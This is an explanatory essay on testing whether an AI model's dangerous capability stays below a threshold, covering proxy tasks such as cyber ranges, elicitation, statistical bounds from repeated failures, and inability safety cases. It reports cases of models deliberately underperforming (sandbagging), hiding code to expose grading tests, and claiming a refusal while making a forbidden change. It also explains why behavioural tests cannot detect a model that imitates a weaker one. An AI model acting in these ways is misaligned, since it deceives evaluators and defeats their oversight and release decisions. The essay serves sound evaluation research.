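# Testing whether an AI model's capability stays below a threshold

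## What it means to show that a model cannot do something

Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a defended network unaided. Sometimes a developer needs to show that a model lacks such an ability in order to release it, or to release it with lighter protections. The developer is then claiming a capability ceiling, which is an upper limit on how well a model can do a task under stated conditions of access, effort and modification.

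A 2026 test illustrates the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login credentials. It has to gain control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, and it is told only this goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Sol was no longer new by then, but if a regulator had seen this result before the model's release, the failures alone would not have shown whether Sol was able to break in, which is what the regulator would have needed to know to make a decision.

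Two later OpenAI models solved the same network, so an impossible task cannot explain the earlier failures. Distinguishing between the remaining explanations requires some terminology.

### Capability, thresholds and proxy tasks

A model's capability is what it can do when its output is a real attempt at the task, and its willingness is whether it makes that attempt when asked. If a user asks for attack code and the model declines, the user learns about its willingness but almost nothing about whether it could have written the code.

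Capability affects release decisions mainly through thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, above which a developer's or regulator's rules require stricter safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one, the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It tightened security because it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, though it had not shown that Astra was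 above it.

Testing such a threshold on real targets, such as a hospital's computers, would be irresponsible, so testers use a proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. Zero Energy is one example. Its machines ran security software, but unlike many real company networks, it had no security team watching for intruders, which made the attack easier. It also had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that companies accumulate. These often give attackers a way in, so their absence may have made the attack harder.

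If a model fails at a proxy task, that is decent evidence that it would fail at the real attack when the proxy is easier than the attack, but weak evidence when the proxy is harder or just different. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a proxy may be too narrow, so that a model outside the laboratory succeeds by a route that the testers never set up.

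### Drawing the ability out

How well a model does also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance through prompting, tools, more computation or training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a hacking test, the scaffold might run each command the model writes, return the output, record what has failed, and restart on a clean machine when the model gets stuck.

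Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself, by giving a finished model more training. It has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations, which are worked correct answers, such as an expert's complete solution to a hacking exercise. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the training process rewards good results.

Testers may also ask the developer for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. It writes a convincing phishing email when asked, where the public version would decline. OpenAI gave METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, a similar version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR calls "railfree", alongside the final one (METR, 2026).

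### Why one success outweighs many failures

Put the matter a little more formally. Let *E* be the set of all the ways in which someone might run or modify a model: every prompt, scaffold, budget and course of fine-tuning open to them. For each way *e*, let *s*(*e*) be the model's success rate at the task. The model's capability over *E* is then the best of these rates:

*C*(*E*) = max *s*(*e*), over all *e* in *E*.

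Testers try only some of the ways in *E*, so the best score they find is a lower bound on *C*(*E*) and may be far below it. One successful way of running the model is enough to show that *C*(*E*) is above zero. To show that *C*(*E*) is low, testers need a reason beyond the scores to believe that no untried way does much better. Barnett and Thiergart hold that there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation has reached the best that a model can do.

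A success shows that a model has an ability only if the model used that ability to succeed. It can instead guess the right option in a multiple-choice test, repeat an answer it memorised in training, or cheat. In METR's tests, Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests used to mark its work. Such a run may be evidence of some skill at exploiting software, but not of the skill METR set out to measure. A success also proves the ability only from the model's starting point. A fault in Zero Energy's router let the two Astra models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so their success is weaker evidence that they could carry out an attack from outside.

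Repeated failures can bound the success rate of one fixed set-up, and statistical methods give the number needed. But repeating a set-up provides no information about the others in *E*. A model could fail a thousand times with a badly built scaffold and still succeed on the first try with a good one.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that an agent's score depends on how much computation it may spend. If the score is still rising when the testers stop the run, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. Agents run out of budget first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones of most concern. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, and AISI is working on ways to check for this. Even then, the result applies only to the model and scaffold tested.

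### Four reasons for a low score

A model may do badly on a proxy task because it lacks the ability, because the testers didn't draw the ability out, because it refused, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagged). A low score supports the conclusion that the model's capability is below the threshold only if the model lacks the ability.

*The Master Key Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on transferring skills between models, proposes that a capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. This distinction becomes less clear when testers use fine-tuning. A model that becomes competent after training on a few solved exercises probably already had the skill, while one that needs a hundred thousand may have learned it from scratch. The difference hardly matters when the capability must stay below the threshold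 even if people can train the model themselves, since they end up with a capable model either way.

Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below its ability because the testers did not draw that ability out. The cause is often mundane, such as a tool that returns garbled output or a prompt that leaves out a convention the model needed to know. A subtler case is a model that has most of the parts of a skill. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at each step of a dangerous task might complete the whole task once someone supplies the missing pieces.

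Refusals are easier to catch if someone reads the transcripts, but a scoring program that records only pass or fail counts a refusal as an inability. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own safety tests and found refusals and faulty tool use among the quality problems, as described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Testing a helpful-only model removes most of this difficulty, though the model might keep some reluctance that its developer never noticed.

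Sandbagging is the hardest of the four to exclude. A model sandbags when it performs below its ability in a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that no test that relies on behaviour alone can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. For example, suppose a tester knows that one of two similar programs has a security flaw and the other does not. A model that cannot tell the programs apart has to give the same verdict on both, so it gets one wrong and the tester sees the error. But a model that can tell them apart could choose to give those same answers, and the tester could not distinguish it from a model that really misses the flaw. Anyone who claims inability on the basis of behavioural tests alone therefore has to assume that the model was cooperating.

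The proof is about what tests can guarantee. It assumes that the model can work out how its tester thinks and can produce whatever replies are needed to hide its capability. Real models may be bad at both, and how often they succeed has to be measured.

### A ceiling for whom?

The set *E* depends on who has the model. A customer of a hosted service, where the model runs on the provider's computers, can write prompts, build a scaffold and spend money. The provider can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw the model. Access also varies between customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted security workers a more permissive version of Sol, so two customers could type the same request and get different help. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results come closest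 to showing what a user who has bypassed the safeguards can get, not what an ordinary customer can get.

No provider is watching a thief who has copied the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The thief can train away the refusals, fine-tune on stolen or home-made demonstrations, and try again indefinitely. The main limits are skill and hardware. A thief with only a few chips may be unable to run the model for as long as a rich customer can, so a ceiling that holds for thieves does not necessarily hold for customers.

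With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the relevant effort is that of the most capable person or group who downloads it, now or later. The developer cannot recall the model when somebody publishes a better scaffold next year, so a ceiling on its capability has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, concludes that elicitation testing has to come before release when the developer will have no control afterwards. The provider of a hosted model can rely on a ceiling that holds for some months, because it can test again and tighten access.

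Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish upper bounds on capability, but they accept that tests could, in principle, assess the risk of human misuse. The misuse claim is narrower. It requires only that testers are better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, which is plausible against amateurs but much less so against a state's intelligence service. Testers can get an advantage from helpful-only models and fine-tuning that attackers lack, but they lose it if someone steals the weights, so the argument depends on the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart do not accept that tests could assess the risk from a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

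A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs many qualifications. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to specify the system they tested, including its version and any fine-tuning, and the test conditions, including the form of access, the tools and the budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, treats a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as a claim only about a testing configuration. "Sol cannot break into a hardened network" is too vague to test, but evidence could support or undermine the claim that "no customer of the hosted service could get Sol to break into a hardened network for less than a given sum". Developers who want to rely on such a claim can set out their reasoning in a written argument.

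### What counts as behavioural evidence

Nearly all the evidence that a model cannot do something is behavioural, meaning that it comes from the text the model writes, the commands it issues and the results of those commands. This includes evidence gathered after further training. A tester who fine-tunes a model on hacking exercises changes its weights, but still judges the result by what the model then does.

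The alternative is to search a model's internals, the patterns of numbers it computes as it works, for knowledge that its outputs do not show. This might one day expose a sandbagging model, but the asymmetry remains. By Mahran's argument, if an instrument registers two different internal states as the same, that does not prove that the model fails to distinguish them.

Mahran counts a fine-tuned model as a new agent because its weights have changed, and the proof about perfect imitation applies only to a model as it stands. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a disguise would survive training that rewards the model for doing its best. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

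## How many failures it takes: the statistics of negative results

Suppose testers fix the model version, task, prompt, scaffold and budget for each run. The model has some success rate *p*, the share of runs in which it would succeed if the testers repeated the test forever. They want to conclude from a limited number of runs that *p* is below some limit *p*₀, say 1%.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers start by assuming the dangerous case, that *p* is at least *p*₀. They reject this assumption only when their results would be very improbable if it were true, which by convention means a chance of at most 5%. If they instead assumed inability until something contradicted it, they could keep that assumption without running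 any tests.

### The bound after no successes

If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, faced the same problem in small drug trials where no patient suffers a side effect. They set this chance equal to the error they are willing to accept and solve for *p*. With an error of 5%:

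(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The upper 95% confidence bound is the true success rate *p* at which the probability of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equals 5%. The bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. The more familiar approximate intervals don't work here, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out. They estimate the uncertainty from the observed success rate, so the interval has zero width when that rate is zero.

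| Runs | Upper bound with no success | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Ten runs is a realistic number for an expensive test. AISI gave several leading models about ten runs each at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A model with a 30% success rate would fail all ten runs only about 3% of the time, so ten failures by another model are fair evidence that it is worse. But a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten 35% of the time, so the failures are weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. Showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a success, or up to about 30 billion tokens.

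Partial progress provides a little more evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. A model that stalls halfway is more likely to be truly unable to finish than one that keeps stopping a step short, although the formula gives both the same bound.

One success in 299 runs raises the bound from 1% to only 1.6%, and a test of 473 runs with one success would bring it back under 1%. But a success shows that the model can do the task, so the testers can claim only that it rarely does.

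### What the 95% means

The 95% means that if a model's true rate is at the limit, the test wrongly clears it at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the model being tested is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Ten failures by a model whose close relative has just solved the same network should reassure them less than ten failures by a much weaker model.

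Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for stating such beliefs openly as a probability distribution and updating it on the data. They warn that a cautious upper bound can mislead when someone reuses it in a later calculation. The 26% after ten failures is such a bound, so multiplying it by the damage from an attack gives a figure for expected harm higher than anyone believes.

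The 5% level is a convention. Carter and Woolson accept looser levels for pilot studies, since a larger trial will follow and can reveal a mistake. No later trial can undo the release of an open-weight model, so a stricter level makes sense there. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead derives the level from how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur writes about tests for harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

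### Low rates and repeated attempts

A low success rate is easy to miss in a short test. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents repeatedly on simulated office systems where they could do irreversible damage, for example by pushing through a change that required a committee's approval. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of that task, or 16%. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time. Even 16 runs without damage would not rule out a rate of 17%.

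A low success rate may also not make a model safe in use, because an attacker can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

Testers can work backwards from this to choose *p*₀. Suppose an attacker who makes 100 attempts should have at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and testers need about 5,840 failures without a success to show that it is. If they run only 100 trials without a success, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts could still be as high as 95%.

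The calculation is too pessimistic in some settings. A provider may block the account long before the hundredth attempt. The attacker also has to know which attempt worked, which is obvious for a break-in but not when the attempts are a hundred different laboratory protocols, most of them wrong. And if the model lacks knowledge that the target requires, every attempt on that target may fail for the same reason.

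### Tests that are too small for their claims

A test can also fail a model whose true success rate is below the limit. The test's power is the chance that it passes such a model. With 299 runs and no successes allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 1% test only 74% of the time; otherwise it succeeds at least once and fails the test. Testers can raise the power by planning a larger test that allows one or two successes. For the same model, allowing one success in 473 runs raises the power to 92%, and allowing two in 628 raises it to 97%. Ten runs have no power against a 1% limit, because even ten failures leave a success rate as high as 26% possible.

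Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out exact tests and power curves and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the abilities, but the tests were too small to establish this at those thresholds.

The finding depends on how the tester turns a policy claim into a number. OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" cyber level, for instance, describes what a model can do rather than how often it succeeds. A tester who reads such a definition as "succeeds in most attempts" needs only a handful of failures, while one who assumes a patient attacker needs thousands. Developers could settle this by stating *p*₀ before the test. Many do not publish the figures needed to calculate a bound. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and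 found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

### Stopping early

Deciding whether to extend a test after seeing its results can raise the error rate. Suppose testers plan 299 runs, see one success, and extend the test to 473 runs because one success in 473 is also good enough. Each rule has a 5% error rate by itself, but a model with a true success rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and the combined error rate is 7.6%.

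Sequential tests allow for this from the start. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The testers choose a second success rate, below the limit, at which they would like to clear a model, such as 0.1% when the limit is 1%. After every run, they divide the probability of the results so far at 0.1% by their probability at 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The testers clear the model if the ratio reaches 20 and stop without clearing it if the ratio falls to 0.1.

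A model with no successes passes after 332 runs. Each success adds about 254 to the number of failures it needs. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% passes about 96% of the time, after an average of roughly 410 runs, while the fixed test of similar power needs 628. Stopping once the evidence is strong enough saves these runs. The saving is larger for a clearly capable model. At a true rate of 5%, the testers stop without passing the model after about 40 runs.

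Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This saving must be relative to a fixed test of equal power, since no valid test can clear a model at the 1% limit on fewer than 299 straight failures. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

Testers who stop at a ratio of 20 can also check the results after every run, because a model at or above the limit has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching that ratio, however long the test goes on. *Free Anytime Validity by Sequentializing a Test and Optional Continuation* (2025) describes a revival of such "anytime valid" methods in statistics. They are starting to be used in AI testing too. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks of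 fixed size are either wasteful or unreliable, depending on the question. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise enough.

### Several capabilities at once

A developer may want to rule out ten dangerous capabilities. If all ten are at the limit and the tests are independent, ten tests at the 5% level will wrongly clear at least one capability 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each test must use the 0.5% level. This raises the number of clean runs needed from 299 to 528 for each capability, or 5,280 in all.

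Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the less strict Simes correction. The basic form compares the weakest of the ten results with the 5% level, the next weakest with 4.5%, and so on down to 0.5% for the strongest. Passing any one comparison is enough to reject the hypothesis that all ten capabilities are at or above the limit. Unlike Bonferroni, the Simes correction relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

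A developer needs to correct for multiple tests if it reports a list of capabilities it has ruled out, because each entry is a separate chance to be wrong. It doesn't need the correction if its rule is to release the model only when the model passes all ten tests. Under that rule, the developer would release a dangerous model by mistake only if the model passed the test for every capability that is really over the limit, and the chance of passing each such test is at most 5%.

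### When runs are not independent

Everything so far assumes that runs are independent, which is rarely true when a test has several tasks. A model can do some tasks and not others, so two runs on the same task tend to have the same result. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the choice of task makes no difference to the result and 1 if all runs on a given task have the same result.

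Suppose a model fails all 30 runs on each of ten tasks. If the testers count these as 300 independent runs, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same task. With *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones and the bound rises to about 14%.

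The 14% is rough because it comes from putting the corrected number of runs into the formula for independent trials, which Kaur calls a heuristic. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate. For the same ten tasks and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 7%, which is also far above 1%.

A correlation of 0.5 is in line with published measurements. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents on email, calendar and document tasks, found 0.48 in a pilot study. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Khurdi found a lower value, 0.21, for whether agents did damage, but cautions against comparing it directly with the *ClawsBench* figure, which comes from graded scores. In the example, the design-effect bound rises from 7% to 21%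 as the correlation rises from 0.21 to 0.77.

A test without successes provides no estimate of its own correlation, because every task has the same score. The testers have to use a value from another model or from easier tasks, which may not apply to their test. The lowest GAIA correlation came from the hardest questions, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 6.6% correctly. This single case suggests that correlations may be lower where a model mostly fails.

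The better remedy is to use more tasks and fewer repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues show that spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible minimizes the error in the average score. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Three hundred separate tasks, run once each, would restore the 1% bound if they were a random sample of the tasks that matter. But realistic dangerous tasks are expensive to build. When Mythos Preview was new, AISI had two simulated networks of this kind, and repeated runs on two networks mostly measure performance on those two.

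Human testers can overcount in a similar way. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, that counts as one trial by Kaur's standard. A second trial would need someone else to start from scratch.

### What more runs cannot fix

The bound applies to whatever the testers sampled. If they divide 300 failures equally among ten scaffolds, they have shown that the average success rate across the scaffolds is below about 1%. But an attacker will use the best scaffold, and 30 failures with it show only that its success rate is below 9.5%.

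The bound also applies only to the kinds of task and prompt in the test. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that succeeds only on a kind of request that is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. Such a model could fail every trial in the test and still succeed almost every time in real use. Extending the bound to real use therefore requires an argument that the test resembles that use, which a larger sample from the same test does not provide.

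The bound also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had solved it in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also solved the second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that network before.

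Repeating a test doesn't remove scoring errors either. In Khurdi's study, one family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Khurdi caught this by comparing the database before and after each run. If a scoring method detects only half of the successes, then after 299 runs with no recorded success, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

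Running more trials does little to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is sandbagging or whose ability the testers failed to draw out. Kaur proposes measuring how often the same procedure succeeds on a reference model known to have the ability. If the procedure succeeds with 90% of capable models and wrongly reports success with 10% of incapable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by nine. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the success rate. Even that rate overstates how well the procedure works if the model under test behaves differently from the reference because it can tell that it is being tested.

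## The written argument that a model is not capable enough

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers often have to justify a dangerous system in writing before anyone may operate it. The document, called a safety case, contains claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AISI made safety cases for AI a research programme in 2024.

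An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which holds that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a particular harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the system should be unable to cause the harm even if it tries. To make the argument, the developer names a harm, works out what abilities a model would need to cause it, chooses proxy tasks that measure those abilities, elicits the model's best performance on them, and compares the result with a threshold. If any of these steps fails, the conclusion no longer follows.

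AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that evaluators already make this argument implicitly whenever they treat low scores as a sign of safety. Writing the argument down lets other people see which step they disagree with.

### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out this argument for cyberattacks. They split each broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. Most splits need an extra claim, for example that the list of sub-claims is complete or that a test is a fair substitute for a real attack. The template also records "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence.

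The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues state this in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold. Separate claims about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control support the top-level claim. The developer also has to claim that no major risk is missing and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template develops only the cyber claim.

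The template splits that claim into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks, which nobody has seen yet. Together these cover every attack by definition. Testers can't write a test for an unknown kind of attack, so for novel attacks the template relies on evidence that the developer will watch for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

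This amounts to a promise to react, and it provides no evidence that the model lacks the ability. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn at all. Feakins and colleagues, who write as safety engineers, also object that the template attaches evidence directly to this claim without an argument for why the evidence supports it.

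For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. It should test at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that the same things are easy for AI models and people. That assumption would be false for a model that wrote excellent attack code but couldn't fill in a web form. The list may also be incomplete because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the template suggests working with national cybersecurity authorities.

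### One branch, from scenario to score

The template works through one risk model in full. The attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks, and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the systems that run a power supply. The developer claims that the model cannot raise the attacker to or above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

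The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a target system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, for instance by identifying the file and then the code that contains one. Another tests whether it can exploit them. The challenges are easy to mark because the only check is whether the solver recovered the string.

Two further claims connect these challenges to the power supply. The first is that a model's success at the challenges predicts its success against real infrastructure. An evaluator under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend outside validation. The second is that the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do. The best evidence for this would be an experiment in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only internet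 search to help them, although volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

The developer then chooses how to run the tests. In a human uplift study, people work on the tasks with the model's help. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, alone or with hints from a person. The developer may need both, because an attacker who can build an agent might get more from the model than one who only asks it questions.

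Goemans and colleagues give no scores, so suppose apprentices solve 35% of the flaw-finding challenges and the agent solves 12 of 60, or 20%. Then the narrowest claim in the branch, that the agent scored below the apprentices, is true. If the challenges are a random sample of such tasks, the 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate is about 30%, which is also below the pass mark. The apprentices' 35% is an estimate too, so the real gap could be smaller.

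The developer still has to show that the testers drew out the ability. The template splits this into two claims, one about "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the testers did too little, and one about sandbagging. How much effort is needed depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough for the data analyst, but for a state, testers should keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers should read the transcripts, and testers should watch public leaderboards for new techniques. Even so, some groups keep their best techniques private, and a state might have a secret database of software flaws that would make better training data than anything the testers have.

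The template relies mainly on supervised fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, on the reasoning that a scheming model could not resist the fine-tuning without a sudden jump in capability, which developers might notice by comparing successive models. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models could deceive their testers in this way. Models have become far more capable since, so a developer today needs new evidence to support that judgement.

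### How the chain breaks

AISI considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capability, but warns that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. If the agent had solved 20 of the 60 challenges, its score of 33% would still be below the apprentices' 35%, but the upper bound would be about 45%. A slightly better prompt or a small error in the pass mark would be enough to reverse the conclusion. For more capable systems, AISI expects developers to need other arguments as well, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.

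The argument can also fail before any testing begins. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both basic awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of the best humans. It cited poor scores on proxy tasks as evidence that the model lacked the abilities it would need.

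Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument for three months as an outside team. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they challenged the link it drew between severe harm and the ability to scheme. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These accidents don't prove that a model could do the same on purpose, but they show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change. DeepMind's argument had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

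The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Nothing in the argument ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers still praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit, which allowed them to find the doubtful premise.

However, a clear document does not guarantee that anyone understands it. Developers can now use AI to draft safety cases, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that the result may look coherent without any real human understanding behind it. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the argument, challenge it, and state what they do not understand.

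More fundamentally, Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases lean too heavily on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. This suggests that an inability argument could also use evidence from how the model was developed. For example, a developer that altered training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons has a reason besides the test scores to expect the model to fail, although it still has to check that the change worked.

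### What people could do with a model, and what it might do itself

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examines the elicitation link in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, which separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what an adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do in use, where the real setting could trigger behaviour that it did not show in tests. In both cases, the developer replaces an unknown adversary with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous.

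When the adversary is a person, a red team of testers stands in for the attacker. The developer then has to compare the team's labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the entire pool of lone terrorists. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, the red team can read about it too. But no red team can stand in for all machine learning researchers, so this method cannot put an upper limit on what the whole research community might eventually do with an open-weight model.

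When the adversary is the model, the stand-in is a version of it that tries at least as hard in the test as the real one might in use. One way to get such a version is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform and argues that helpful-only training removes them. For example, a lingering reluctance to do harm would affect many requests, so a few dangerous tasks in the training mix would probably expose and remove it. General training might not remove sandbagging, because a model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most, which the training may never include.

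The developer therefore needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely. It can check whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. A model that sandbagged on only a few tasks might leave an odd-looking gap in its scores, while one that sandbagged on many would have to keep underperforming despite the work of all the engineers trying to improve it.

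This evidence is weakest for abilities that are hard to predict. For example, nobody knows how well a given model should be able to manipulate its own internals to fool a detector, so nobody would notice a suspiciously low score. Redwood thought models at the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging. This may not hold for later models, so developers have to check it again for each new one.

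### When fine-tuning gives an upper limit

If a developer cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely, it can try to remove the behaviour through training. It fine-tunes the model on some of a collection of dangerous tasks and then tests it on the rest. The test score is a credible upper limit if the model would also have underperformed on the training tasks, if training penalised it for doing so, and if the penalty removed the behaviour. Redwood gives reasons why each of these conditions might not hold.

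With many tasks and a random split, underperformance will almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets or in neither. But dangerous tasks are expensive to build. Redwood imagines ten tasks, split five and five, one of which tests whether a model will collude with other AI systems. If the model sandbags only on collusion and that task is in the test set, training doesn't correct the sandbagging, and the low score looks like inability. If the task is in the training set, the test no longer measures collusion. Even if the model sandbags on two of the ten tasks, a random split puts one in each set only 56% of the time.

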